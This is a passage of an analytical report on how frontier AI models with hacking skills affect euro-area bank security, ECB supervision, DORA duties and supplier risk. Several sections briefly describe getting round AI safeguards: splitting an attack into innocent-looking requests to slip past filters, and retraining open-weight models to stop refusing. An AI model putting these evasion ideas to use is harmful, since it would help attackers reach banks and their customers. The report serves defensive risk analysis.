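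Lindner also concluded that China must already have broken in, but he gave no evidence. If hobbyists could get in by guessing an address, a state's hackers presumably could have too, but this doesn't show that they did.

### OpenAI's models

GPT-5.5 appeared about two weeks after Mythos. AISI published its first results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) compared them with those for Mythos. GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos, but did better on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. Axios concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

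The gap looked larger two weeks later, when a newer version of Mythos succeeded in six of ten attempts in AISI's tests and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, but that is too few attempts to draw a firm conclusion. If the two models were equally good and had nine successes between them, Mythos would still lead by at least this much nearly one time in five. Epoch AI's index is a better guide because it combines many tests, and it suggests that GPT-5.5 was somewhat weaker but still close.

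On the morning of the interview, Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) noted that GPT-5.5 was generally available. The post added that a smaller, cheaper model was just as good with more guidance from its user. Elderson didn't mention GPT-5.5 and spoke as though wider access still lay ahead. His forecast was, if anything, too cautious, because the public already had access to a comparable model, though not yet without safeguards.

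According to The Decoder, AISI thinks that hacking skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and working autonomously, which would explain how a rival could catch up so quickly. A company that makes its model better at writing software will therefore tend to make it better at breaking software too, whether or not it means to. The ESRB drew the same conclusion in July and expected models with similar or greater capabilities soon. It added that a model deliberately trained to find weaknesses could presumably do even better.

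OpenAI was also making a version for defenders. On 7 May it began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). OpenAI later described this preview as "permissive-only", which apparently means that it refused fewer requests than the ordinary GPT-5.5 but was no more capable. The ordinary model may therefore already have had the same skills, limited only by its safeguards.

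The Hacker News' *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Patch Security Flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June. The release was part of Daybreak, a programme announced in May that resembles Project Glasswing. Daybreak also lets security companies build OpenAI's models into their own products, so defenders can benefit without joining the programme. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, OpenAI reported scores of 85.6% for the full GPT-5.5-Cyber and 81.8% for GPT-5.5. Mythos had scored 83%. The companies may have set up their tests differently, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the three models performed at about the same level on this test.

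### Fable 5 and later models

Anthropic itself released a model of this class to the public, Fable 5, within about a month of the interview. Fable 5 is the filtered counterpart of Mythos 5, and any customer could use it from then on, except when the American export order interrupted access. Elderson's forecast was therefore correct for Anthropic's own technology as well as for a competitor's.

The filters were then the main barrier between ordinary customers and a model as capable as Mythos 5. They are hard to get right, partly because an attacker can split an attack into requests that each look harmless. Nobody has publicly shown that criminals bypassed the filters to attack a bank.

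Elderson also predicted that more capable models could follow "in relatively quick succession", and they did. By November, Anthropic had moved on to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI to GPT-6.2 Astra. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis ranked the model third overall, behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

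These rankings measure general ability. It is less clear how much each new model added in cybersecurity, and Epoch AI considered Mythos 5 only modestly better than its predecessor in that area. Still, a bank that planned its defences around the April model would have had to revise them several times by December, which is what Elderson had warned about.

The time between finishing a model and releasing it publicly may now grow again. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause does not bind other companies or affect models already on the market.

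### Models that anyone can download

Filters help much less when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run this "open-weight" model privately and retrain it to stop refusing requests. No company can see what they ask for or close their account. The release of a good open-weight model therefore matters more to criminals than the release of a better commercial one.

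The ECB addressed the lag between Mythos and other models on 16 November in *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn and colleagues, 2026), a special feature of its *Financial Stability Review* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), the feature found that Chinese models had matched Mythos on simpler cybersecurity tests four months after its April release. Only the most advanced models could manage the harder tests. In general, American models led, Chinese ones caught up within months and European ones progressed more slowly.

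Four months is a short time, but a model that matches Mythos on a simple test may still be weaker. Mythos solved every problem in Cybench, so a weaker model that also solves them all will get the same score. Banks should probably worry more about results on harder tests, which are closer to a real attack because the model has to complete many steps or defeat several defences. The Chinese models apparently still lagged on these harder tests in the ECB's benchmark data, which date from 11 November, seven months after the announcement of Mythos.

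EconoTimes reports that Chinese developers often let users download and modify their models, but it doesn't name the models that matched Mythos, and some of these may have been available only through their makers. By August, criminals probably had, or would soon have, free models that could do the easier parts of Mythos's work, but there isn't enough evidence to say they had a free model that matched Mythos.

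In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months, which looks reasonable so far. OpenAI already had one before the forecast, and the Chinese companies had partly caught up by August.

### What criminals need besides a model

Criminals need more than a capable model to succeed. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, links the medium-term risk to who can get the most advanced tools, whether they have the computing power to run them, and whether they have an economic incentive.

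Criminals have a financial incentive to attack if the chance of success multiplied by the expected gain exceeds the cost. Suppose a criminal expects to gain $200,000 from a successful attack and an expert charges $50,000 to write the exploit. The attack must succeed more than 25% of the time to be profitable. If a model can write the exploit for $2,000, roughly the cost per exploit with Mythos in Anthropic's Windows test, the attack must succeed only more than 1% of the time.

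The ESRB expects the spread of similar capabilities to increase the number of attackers who can threaten a financial institution. The ECB's November article also predicts that attackers will have an advantage, at least in the near term. Attackers can use cheap AI agents, while banks have to pay for the most advanced models, follow rules on using them, and wait for decisions slowed by regulation. Chinese models cost much less than American ones and suit large amounts of routine work, such as checking thousands of systems for a known flaw.

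But criminals have other methods that may remain cheaper. A thief who can spend a few dollars to trick an employee into revealing a password gains little from a $2,000 exploit. A better model changes his behaviour only if the exploit works where the trick fails or brings him more money. This may be one reason why hacking need not increase as fast as hacking skills spread.

### What the ECB's incident data can show

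*Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* also uses records of cyberattacks, which Wendelborn and colleagues retrieved on 10 November from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents. These records are poorly suited to finding AI-aided attacks on banks. The repository covers publicly reported attacks that have a political dimension or involve critical infrastructure. EconoTimes notes that it leaves out many ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. A bank's most likely attackers want money, so the repository misses many of their attacks.

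Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The repository broadened its rules for inclusion on 1 February 2023, which may explain part of the increase after that date. Reporting delays lower the counts for recent months, including those since Mythos appeared. Suppose attacks rose from 100 in one half-year to 130 in the next, but 30% of the latest ones had not yet reached the database. It would show 91 attacks for the second half-year, a fall of 9% instead of the actual 30% rise.

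The article's conclusions about attackers' advantages therefore depend mainly on the cost and abilities of AI models, much less on a measured rise in AI-aided attacks. In July the ESRB had acknowledged that data on how the new models perform in real-world use were limited. Most of the available data concerned their success in finding flaws.

European officials became more worried in the autumn, but mostly about what could happen. According to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026), Christine Lagarde called cyber threats amplified by AI her biggest immediate concern for global finance. On 3 December, Clancy (2026) reported in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* that authorities were under pressure to develop "quick and dirty" answers. In the foreword to the November *Financial Stability Review*, the ECB's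 vice-president, Boris Vujčić, mentions rising cyber threats, but the shocks he lists the euro-area economy as having withstood that year are energy disruptions, trade frictions and extreme weather. He would probably have included a cyberattack that shut down a large bank.

### The theft from Binance

Hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance in late October. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (The Record, November 2026) reports that the FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hacking activity it calls TraderTraitor. The attribution is fairly strong because the FBI has access to intelligence, though outsiders cannot fully check it.

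The role of AI is less certain. Futurism reported in November that Binance's own investigation described months of preparation by the thieves, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that the tool belonged to Binance, that the other steps needed no AI, and that the only new element was the victim's use of AI.

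Segal's argument is persuasive but limited. North Korean hackers were stealing very large sums long before Mythos existed. In February 2025 the FBI blamed TraderTraitor for taking about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit. So the size of the Binance theft doesn't prove that the thieves had a powerful new model. But the argument only covers what the theft required. The thieves may have used AI for steps they could also have done by hand, such as preparing the interviews, which might have saved them time without leaving any trace.

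The theft is a poor example of what Elderson described. Nothing in these accounts indicates that a model discovered flaws, chained them or reverse-engineered patches. Patching software quickly would not have protected Binance against a sham job interview. The theft is more relevant to banks as a warning that their own AI tools can become targets, especially tools that can read internal systems or act on them. Elderson advised banks to use more AI tools to look for flaws but said nothing about securing those tools.

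Binance is also not a bank, and the ECB does not supervise it. Cryptocurrency exchanges are unusually tempting targets because a thief can move the proceeds within minutes and no central authority can reverse the transfer, whereas a bank often has some chance of stopping or recalling a fraudulent payment. The theft is therefore weak evidence of how much a euro-area bank could lose in a similar attack.

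### Why a lack of reports proves little

Euro-area banks may have suffered serious attacks by a Mythos-like model even if none have been reported. DORA requires banks to report major incidents to their authorities, but not to publish a technical account of each one. A bank may also not yet know that someone has broken in, especially if the intruder is quietly copying data.

Even a bank that discovers an attack may be unable to tell whether AI was involved. Its records show which requests reached its systems, and an exploit usually looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. The AI company might have a record of the conversation, but not if the attacker ran an open-weight model on his own computer. Lagarde described attackers as anonymous and difficult to trace, and their tools are harder still to trace. In the PHP attacks of October, for example, researchers used AI to find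 the flaws, but it is not known whether attackers used it to exploit them.

The lack of reports is more reassuring if such attacks are likely to become public. Suppose someone initially sees a 30% chance that at least one hit a euro-area bank between May and December. The lack of reports lowers that chance to about 26% if only one attack in five would become public and have its use of AI identified, and to about 8% if four in five would.

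Cases with more visible harm are closer to the second figure. If a large bank could not make payments, customers would notice within minutes. The bank could hardly hide a week-long failure, although it might not know or reveal how the attacker got in. Stolen data or a small theft could stay secret for months. The silence is therefore some evidence that Mythos-like models had not shut down a major euro-area bank by December, but very little evidence that nobody had used such a model to break into one.

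It is also weak evidence for the opposite view, that such attacks are happening everywhere and banks are concealing them. Filters may have stopped many would-be attackers, banks may have repaired the flaws in time, or criminals may have found their old methods good enough. Nobody can tell from the public record which explanation is right. A supervisor could judge somewhat better because it sees incident reports that banks do not publish, but it would still rely on the banks to find out how each attacker had worked.

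## Banks' dependence on suppliers and their readiness for disruption

Finally, Elderson asked banks to plan for a higher probability of severe disruptions, because attackers might target the outside services they rely on. His reasoning is sound, because many banks use the same few suppliers and a break-in at one supplier can affect them all. The evidence on banks' readiness is mixed. A 2024 exercise confirmed that they had arrangements for recovering from a serious attack, but the ECB's annual review in November 2026 reportedly found deficiencies at 92% of banks.

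### How one flaw could stop many banks

Banks in the EU buy cloud computing, security services and AI models from a limited number of companies, and much of their software contains the same open-source components. The ESRB calls these common exposures. Two banks that have no dealings with each other may still run nearly identical technology, so an attacker who finds a way into one may be able to get into the other the same way.

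The trouble could spread through a shared supplier, such as a hypothetical company that processes payments for 40 banks and whose servers use a free, open-source library to read incoming messages.

1. The library's maintainers publish a patch. An attacker reverse-engineers it with an AI model and has an exploit within hours.
2. The payment company is still testing the patch. The attacker breaks in through the old version, reaches the machines that hold the banks' payment files, and encrypts the files.
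3. The company shuts down its systems to contain the damage. All 40 banks lose the service at once, although nobody has touched their own computers. Some also cut their connections to the company in case the attacker follows them, and want proof that it is safe before they reconnect. The outage therefore lasts longer than the repair.
4. Customers do not receive their wages and cannot pay their rent or their suppliers.
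5. Other banks were expecting money from the 40. Without it, some lack the cash for their own payments that day and have to delay them or borrow at short notice. Trades in shares and bonds fail because one side has not paid, and worried depositors move their money to banks that still work.

According to the ESRB, how far such an attack spreads depends on the market share of the supplier or library. In the example, the library could matter more than the payment company because many other firms may use it too.

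A shared supplier can be as reliable as the banks' own systems and still make the financial system more fragile. Suppose that 100 banks each have a 1% chance of a long outage in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, one bank a year has an outage on average, and the chance that ten or more do in the same year is below one in ten million. If all 100 depend instead on one supplier with a 1% chance of failing, the average is still one bank a year, but about once a century all 100 stop on the same day. The ESRB similarly argues that the system has been stable partly because attacks rarely succeeded and seldom overlapped, and that cheap automated attacks could change both.

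Hiring a second supplier protects a bank less if both suppliers rely on the same component. If two suppliers each have a 1% chance of failing in a year, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both fail in the same year is only 0.01%. But if half of each supplier's risk comes from a shared component, that chance is about 0.5%, fifty times higher, and the bank has paid for a second contract that only halves its risk. To find out whether its suppliers share a component, a bank has to examine their suppliers too.

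Under DORA, banks keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The ESRB expects these registers to help identify dependencies, but warns that they may miss those further down the chain, including open-source components, and that some financial firms do not have to keep one. No single bank can repair a flaw at a large cloud company. The ESRB concludes that AI companies, software makers, financial firms and authorities would have to act together, and that no existing framework seems sufficient if several of these risks materialise at once.

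Suppliers already cause a third of reported ICT failures, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). The article draws on the EU regulators' first annual report under DORA, which describes technology risk as highly interconnected and international. A third is a large share, but it suggests that most failures begin elsewhere, presumably inside the firms themselves. Reports under DORA cover ordinary breakdowns as well as attacks, so the figure does not show how often an attacker reached a bank through a supplier.

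### The attack on ICBC in 2023

In his Zurich speech, Elderson gave a real example of a financially strong bank that could not operate normally. In 2023 a ransomware attack hit the American business of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), the world's largest bank by assets. ICBC had plenty of money, but the attack disrupted settlement of US government bond trades, the step in which buyers pay and sellers hand over the bonds. Staff had to find manual ways to meet the bank's obligations, and reportedly sent a courier across downtown Manhattan with a USB stick.

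Elderson called the victim ICBC's New York branch, but ICBC said at the time that the attack had hit a separate securities subsidiary, ICBC Financial Services, and had not affected the branch. The difference matters a little because only one unit of a very large group stopped working.

The case supports his claim that capital does not keep a bank running. It is less good as an illustration of his point about outside infrastructure, since the attackers broke into ICBC's own systems and not a supplier's. But ICBC's trading partners were in the position he described. Their systems were working, and they still could not complete some trades because another firm in the chain had failed. (CrowdStrike's faulty update of 2024, which he also mentioned, is a better example of a supplier stopping its customers, though it involved no attacker.)

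### The ESRB's three hypothetical scenarios

The ESRB's July note ends with three hypothetical scenarios, in order of severity, intended to help authorities discuss how AI-aided attacks might harm the financial system. The ESRB assigns them no probabilities and does not present them as forecasts.

In the mildest scenario, criminal gangs use AI models to steal money from smaller banks, other financial firms and companies that hold cryptocurrency. Most of the banks lose little, and the authorities have to take over only one, which they wind down or restructure. Several cryptocurrency firms go bankrupt. Small banks are hurt more when customers move their deposits to larger banks, fearing that their own bank will be attacked next. Rating agencies then downgrade the smaller banks, which makes it more expensive for them to borrow and causes more money to leave. Even a small bank that was never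 attacked could be harmed in this way.

In another scenario, foreign intelligence services with the best models break into most large EU banks and financial authorities within three months and stay there without causing an outage. The banks notice oddities but attribute them to noise in their systems, while the ECB sees more sophisticated attacks but remains convinced that it is safe. Over the years, foreign competitors use the stolen information to win business from European banks. Elderson's advice on resilience plans would do little here, because such plans take effect when a service stops.

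The most severe scenario is the closest to his warning. A hostile state obtains a powerful model. Western intelligence agencies expect it to attack defence firms, energy and water, but it targets shared financial infrastructure instead, including payment systems and the firms that settle trades. Fearing that the model will soon leak, the state attacks early, spreads false information to frighten the public, and gives the model to criminals so that they join in. The backup arrangements are inadequate, and the whole EU financial system suffers lasting damage.

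The ESRB has good reason to single out this shared infrastructure, because it is hard to replace. A bank can move from one cloud company to another, slowly and at some expense, but there may be only one firm that settles a given kind of trade. The scenario requires several things to go wrong at once, including an intelligence failure, a leak and a successful disinformation campaign, so it is more useful for testing plans than for judging how worried to be.

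The ESRB's scenarios, which use information up to 1 June 2026, are already partly out of date. The mildest one assumes that nobody in the EU has authorised access to such models, which is now too pessimistic because ENISA has Mythos 5 and banks can use Fable.

### What a resilience plan contains

A resilience plan starts with the services that customers and other banks depend on most, such as payments and access to deposits. For each service, the bank lists what it needs, including staff, software, data and suppliers. It then decides how long the service can be down before the harm becomes intolerable, and how much loss of recent data is acceptable. The limit on downtime might be two hours for large payments between banks and several days for new mortgage applications.

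A bank's backups have to meet its limits on both data loss and downtime. A bank that copies its accounts every four hours can lose up to four hours of transactions. If it then needs ten hours to load and check the copy, it can't meet a two-hour limit on downtime. The bank should also keep a copy where an intruder in its network can't reach it, because ransomware gangs often try to destroy the backups first. Even then, it has to check that the copy is clean, since an intruder who was in the network for weeks may have tampered with it.

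Manual workarounds can handle very little of a bank's normal load while its systems are down. For example, if a bank normally makes 200,000 payments a day, 50 people each completing 20 payments an hour for eight hours would manage 8,000, or 4%. The bank must decide in advance which payments belong to that 4%, because nobody will have time to work it out during the crisis. Elderson does not make clear whether ICBC's use of a courier was part of a plan that worked or the result of not having one.

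The plan also has to specify who may switch a system off. According to the ESRB, an intruder has more time inside if the bank waits for people to confirm an attack, but a false alarm may interrupt a critical service if software responds automatically. Waiting is more dangerous when attacks are faster, though the risk of false alarms remains.

Recovery tests show whether a bank's preparations work. Restoring one server at a quiet time does little to show that a bank could restore 500 while customers are calling. For Elderson's purposes, the most useful test is one in which an important supplier is unavailable. A supplier may have agreed by contract to restore its service within four hours, but it may be unable to do so if an attacker has locked it out of its own systems.

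Before May 2026, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, already said in its definition of operational resilience that a bank "should assume that disruptions will occur". Elderson said that disruption had become more likely, which affects what precautions are worth paying for. Suppose that a standby payment connection costs €1 million a year and would prevent a loss of €50 million in an outage. It is worth buying if the chance of an outage is above 2% a year, so a bank that raises its estimate from 1% to 3% should now buy it. Elderson gave no probabilities, so each bank has to make its own estimates, which will be little better than guesses for events that have hardly ever happened.

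### The 2024 cyber stress test

In 2024, two years before Mythos, the ECB ran a cyber resilience stress test to see how well 109 banks could recover if their defences failed. It assessed 28 of them more thoroughly on how they would respond to what Elderson called "a severe but plausible cybersecurity incident". The security company Bitdefender writes that banks had to act as though someone had breached their core systems.

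Elderson reported that the banks had frameworks for responding to and recovering from severe incidents, and that some had areas to improve. By June 2026, about two years after the test, they had dealt with almost three-quarters of the findings. This is decent progress, but the count does not show how serious the remaining findings were, and banks may well have done the easy repairs first. The ECB also knows less about the other 81 banks than about the 28 it examined closely, since describing a recovery procedure is easier than carrying it out.

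Even in a speech about AI, Elderson did not describe the exercise as a test against AI-powered attacks, though some press reports have. If the exercise begins with the core systems already breached, a bank faces much the same work whether a person or a model wrote the exploit.

For the same reason, Mythos did not make the results obsolete. A bank that could restore its accounts in 2024 can probably still do so. But the test appears to have dealt with a breach of the bank's own systems, so it gives little information about the loss of a shared supplier or several attacks at once, the two dangers that Elderson and the ESRB now emphasise. For example, a bank that planned to call in outside specialists might find that 30 other banks had called the same team that morning.

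Since 2023, the ECB has also rehearsed its own response to a large cyber incident. In these exercises, supervisors have to detect the incident, share information and coordinate with each other, possibly while their own systems are down.

### The annual review of 2026

On 19 November the ECB (2026) published the results of its annual review of banks, the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP). It kept capital requirements broadly stable for 2027 and made financial and operational resilience central to its priorities. According to trend.at's *EZB* (2026), banks' capital and liquidity had stayed robust despite the wars in Ukraine and Iran.

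The results on technology were much worse. Walker (2026) reports in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* that 92% of lenders had deficiencies and nearly three-quarters scored poorly. The ECB directly supervises about 110 banks, so 92% would be roughly 100 of them.

The 92% of banks most likely includes every bank where supervisors found at least one weakness in this area. The figure does not mean that 92% of banks' systems were faulty, or that 92% of banks would collapse in an attack. It could be this high even if banks performed fairly well. If supervisors checked 20 separate points at each bank, and a bank had an 88% chance of passing each one, about 92% of banks would still fail at least one. The 92% might include both a bank whose only weakness was an out-of-date list of suppliers and a bank that could not restore its payment system.

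The scores are more worrying because they reflect how serious the problems are. The ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025) describes a scale from 1 for low risk to 4 for high risk. In 2025, only about a quarter of banks had an overall score of 3 or worse, and the average was 2.5, the best since 2016. Three-quarters of banks can hardly have fallen to an overall score of 3 or worse within a year in which their capital remained robust. So the poor scores of 2026 are presumably the separate scores for operational and technology risk, and "poor" probably means 3 or worse.

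Mythos probably did not cause many of these weaknesses. Scores for operational and IT risk were relatively stable in 2025, and the ECB was already ordering banks to fix deficiencies in how they would keep their technology running during a disruption. It also warned that banks depended heavily on critical suppliers outside the EU. More capable attackers would make old weaknesses more dangerous, and supervisors may have judged those weaknesses more strictly for that reason.

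The review is consistent with the progress after the stress test because the two results measure different things. Banks had dealt with three-quarters of the findings from the stress test, while nearly three-quarters of lenders received poor scores in the broader review. If every bank had eight findings in 2024 and had since resolved six, three-quarters of the findings would be resolved, but every bank would still have a deficiency.

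The ECB plans to keep pressing banks on operational resilience, which is the second of two priorities for 2027 to 2029 in its *Priorities & risks*. Banks with serious unresolved shortcomings will have to fix them faster.

### Elderson's remark that no major bank had come close to failing

In Zurich, Elderson said that cyberattacks had not yet caused widespread disruption in finance or threatened the viability of a major bank. He credited years of investment by banks and closer attention from supervisors. He acknowledged in a footnote that some attacks had interrupted payments, delayed services and, in a few cases, caused notable losses. He also described a case in which criminals used AI-generated identities to create thousands of fake customers at a bank and took out loans in their names, costing the bank millions.

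A bank can lose its payment service for a week and remain viable, so the remark could be true even if customers have suffered a good deal of harm. It is also consistent with the review's findings, because a bank may have serious weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited. But the review makes his explanation less convincing. If three-quarters of banks score poorly on this risk, good preparation can't be the only reason none has come close to failing. Luck may have played a part, and so may attackers' preference for stealing money over shutting a bank down.

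The record is also too short to be strong evidence. If an attack that endangered a major bank came at random, once every ten years on average, there would still be a 37% chance of a decade without one. Elderson himself argued that good defences had raised the "price of admission" for attackers, and that AI models would lower it again. If he was right, the years without such an attack are a poor guide to future risk.

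Elderson said that the cost of attacking banks had led many attackers to choose less well-prepared sectors. He cited a University of Maryland database in which finance ranks about fourth among industries by number of attacks, behind public administration, healthcare and technology. Banks depend on some of those less-prepared sectors, so their better defences may have pushed some attackers toward the technology companies that serve them. An attack on such a company would be counted as an attack on the supplier, but it could still halt a bank's operations.

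Elderson followed the remark with a warning against complacency and said that some banks' preparedness was "still weak". Given the November review, "some" seems to understate how many banks were poorly prepared.

### The burden on smaller banks

The ESRB expects smaller and less well-equipped institutions to carry a disproportionate burden, because many of the costs of defence are fixed. A bank of any size needs security software, specialists and staff to deal with supervisors. If these cost €3 million a year, they take a tenth of the profit of a bank that earns €30 million, but only a thousandth for one that earns €3 billion. Smaller banks also find it harder to attract specialists, because larger banks can pay them more.

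Elderson accepted that small and medium-sized banks would struggle to match the technology budgets of large ones, but called this "no reason for inaction", much as he had said about access to Mythos. He said banks were earning well and could afford to invest. That is true of the sector as a whole, but less helpful to a small bank with thin profits. He also said the ECB would share good practices, which might be especially useful to smaller banks.

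In the May interview, Elderson promised small, simple banks lighter supervision, including changes to how often and how deeply supervisors assess and stress-test them. In June he insisted that such relief must not come at the expense of prudent risk management. These positions fit together a little awkwardly, but they are compatible if supervisors cut back on topics other than recovery plans. If supervisors also test small banks' recovery plans less often, they will know least about the banks likely to have the most trouble with an attack.

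In the ECB's 2025 review, operational and IT risk was one of the main areas of weakness at the largest, globally important banks. These banks have more money for security than smaller banks, but they also have far more systems to secure, often inherited from banks they took over.

Small banks can lower their costs by pooling them. The ESRB suggests that existing industry initiatives could extend their work to frontier AI models, so that banks respond to the threat together. Many small banks already share technology. Germany's savings banks, for example, use the same provider, Finanz Informatik. A shared provider can afford specialists that no single savings bank could, and it can install a patch once for all its customers. But a successful attack on it could affect hundreds of banks at once, which is the kind of common exposure the ESRB describes. Pooling is probably still the better choice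 for a bank that could not defend itself alone, provided the members can keep basic services going for some days without the provider.

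## What the ECB asked of banks after the interview

Elderson's interview was not binding, but within eight weeks the ECB had turned much of it into a formal request. On 7 July 2026 Claudia Buch, chair of the Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of all the banks the ECB supervises directly and asked each to submit by 31 October a plan against AI-aided attacks. Her letter covers more than the interview and is more carefully worded. It created no new law, because banks' duties in this area already come from DORA. The ECB was still assessing the plans on 7 December and has published nothing about their quality.

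### DORA and the ECB's powers

DORA is an EU regulation, so it applies to banks directly, without the need for national laws. A single incident can trigger most of its duties.

DORA requires banks to list their critical systems, such as those for payments, protect them, back them up and test them at least once a year. Supervisors also select banks for a more demanding test, normally every three years, in which hired testers copy the methods of real attackers. If an intruder shuts down a bank's payment system, the bank must decide whether the incident is major. If it is, the bank must notify its supervisor within four hours of that decision and no later than 24 hours after noticing the problem. It must then submit a fuller report within 72 hours of the first notice and a final one within a month of the fuller report.

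The bank is still responsible for the system even if it belonged to a supplier. It must have recorded the contract in its register and kept the right to inspect the supplier and to end the contract. DORA also allows, but does not require, the bank to tell other banks how the intruder got in.

The European Supervisory Authorities, the three EU bodies for banking, insurance and securities markets, oversee the suppliers that matter most to the financial sector, such as large cloud companies. They can demand information from these suppliers, inspect them and make recommendations, but they cannot simply order them to install a patch.

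The reporting duty has made it harder to follow trends. In a footnote to his June speech, Elderson said that the number of cyber incidents banks reported to the ECB rose sharply up to the end of 2024. Later figures are not comparable, because DORA sets different thresholds and banks now report fewer cyber incidents. *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), from the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that in June the European Supervisory Authorities found relatively few cyber-related cases among the major incidents, which suggested that systems were working well. This finding is less reassuring because the thresholds may account for part of the low number.

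DORA gives final responsibility for technology risk to a bank's management body, usually its board. The board must approve the strategy, decide how much disruption the bank will tolerate, provide the money and keep its own knowledge up to date. This gave the ECB a legal reason to write to chief executives rather than heads of security. There was also a practical reason. A security team can recommend taking the payment system offline for an hour to install a patch, but it usually can't make that decision alone, and it can't increase its own budget.

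When a bank falls short, its Joint Supervisory Team normally first discusses the weakness and recommends a remedy. If that does not work, the ECB can issue a formal decision requiring the bank to act by a set date. A bank that ignores the decision risks a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. For a bank with a turnover of €10 million a day, the maximum would be €500,000 a day, or about €90 million in all. The ECB can also raise a bank's capital requirement, restrict its business and, in serious cases, remove its managers. These powers come from the regulation that set up European banking supervision and predate DORA.

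### From the May meeting to the ESRB's warning

The ECB first discussed the matter with banks as a group at its meeting in late May. According to Elderson, they talked about what frontier AI models meant for banks' resilience and what practical steps banks needed to take. A few days later, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) noted that American regulators had set no formal expectations. The ECB would not issue its written expectations for about another six weeks, but it was already moving faster than the American regulators, even though the largest American banks had access to Mythos and the banks the ECB supervised did not.

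On 3 June, at a Goldman Sachs conference on European financial companies in Zurich, Elderson said the ECB would send all banks what supervisors call a "dear CEO letter" and then follow up with individual banks. He wanted banks to act before attackers used the new models more widely. The ECB would also point out good practices, which he said were not legally binding. A bank could follow none of them and still comply fully with the law, provided that it did something better suited to its own risks.

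The ESRB then issued a formal warning dated 25 June. It published the warning on 7 July, the same day as the ECB's letter, together with the longer note that contains its three scenarios. Unlike an ESRB recommendation, the warning does not require its recipients to act on it or explain why they have not.

According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the ESRB considers the new models a source of systemic risk, meaning that they could damage the whole financial system and not only single firms. It is particularly concerned about the systems that make payments and settle trades. It wants their operators, public and private, to review their defences thoroughly, and the authorities in charge of them to make sure that they are protected. These requests address the part of Elderson's advice that banks could do least about, since a bank can plan for the failure of the system that settles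 its trades but can't patch that system itself.

The ESRB went beyond the evidence when it stated that the models could autonomously execute "full-scale cyberattacks". Public tests at the time had shown this only on undefended, simulated networks. The warning doesn't depend on this claim, since faster discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities would be enough to justify a review.

### What the July letter asked for

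Buch "is calling on" banks to assess the threat and draw up a plan. Only the plan was due in October, and banks propose their own dates for the repairs. *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the letter when it describes it as an order, as does its headline about fixing "AI cyber gaps" by 31 October. But a bank that sent no plan could have expected a binding decision soon, so the distinction probably matters less to the people who had to write the plans than to lawyers.

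In the letter, the ECB first asks banks to deal "without delay" with the weaknesses that supervisors had already found in inspections, targeted reviews and the 2024 stress test. This is perhaps its most demanding request, because a bank can debate whether a general suggestion suits it, but an open finding concerns a fault that supervisors have already recorded at that particular bank. About a quarter of the findings from the stress test were still open in June.

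Each plan has to set out concrete measures, who is responsible for them, what resources they will get and when the bank will carry them out. An annex suggests specific actions in six areas, four for the short term and two for structural change.

In the short term, a bank first needs a complete list of its technology, including bought software and open-source components, because it can't patch a program it doesn't know it has. It should then expose as little of this technology as possible to the internet, watch what remains exposed, and repair the outer systems before the inner ones. It should also patch faster and monitor access records and network traffic more closely for signs of an intruder. Boards should check whether they have enough staff and money for this work. Banks should find out whether their suppliers are ready to patch faster, since the banks remain "fully accountable" for work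 they have outsourced.

The structural measures are based on the assumption that some attackers will get in anyway. Buch recommends "defence-in-depth", or several layers of protection, so that an intruder who gets past one meets another. A bank can divide its network into sealed sections, give each employee and program only the access it needs, and check every request again even when it comes from inside the bank (an approach called zero trust). It should replace technology that its makers no longer support or, where replacement isn't possible, protect that technology by other means. It should also rehearse harder cases than before, including very fast attacks, attacks through a zero-day that affects many systems at once, and the loss of a cloud service.

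Buch also wants banks to revise their risk tolerances, the limits that a board sets on the risks the bank may run. An outdated limit can keep a bank from noticing that its risk has grown. Suppose a board allows 30 days for installing ordinary patches, and staff report every month how many are late. When attackers start to write exploits in a day instead of three weeks, the bank is exposed for much longer, but the report will still show no late patches, so nobody will raise an alarm until the board changes the limit.

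The plans went to the Joint Supervisory Teams, which discuss them with the banks and monitor progress. The ECB also compares all the plans, in what it calls a horizontal analysis, and has promised to share the conclusions. The comparison can reveal what no single plan would, such as how many banks are counting on the same outside specialists after an attack. Supervisors still need tests and inspections to find out whether the banks would carry out their plans well.

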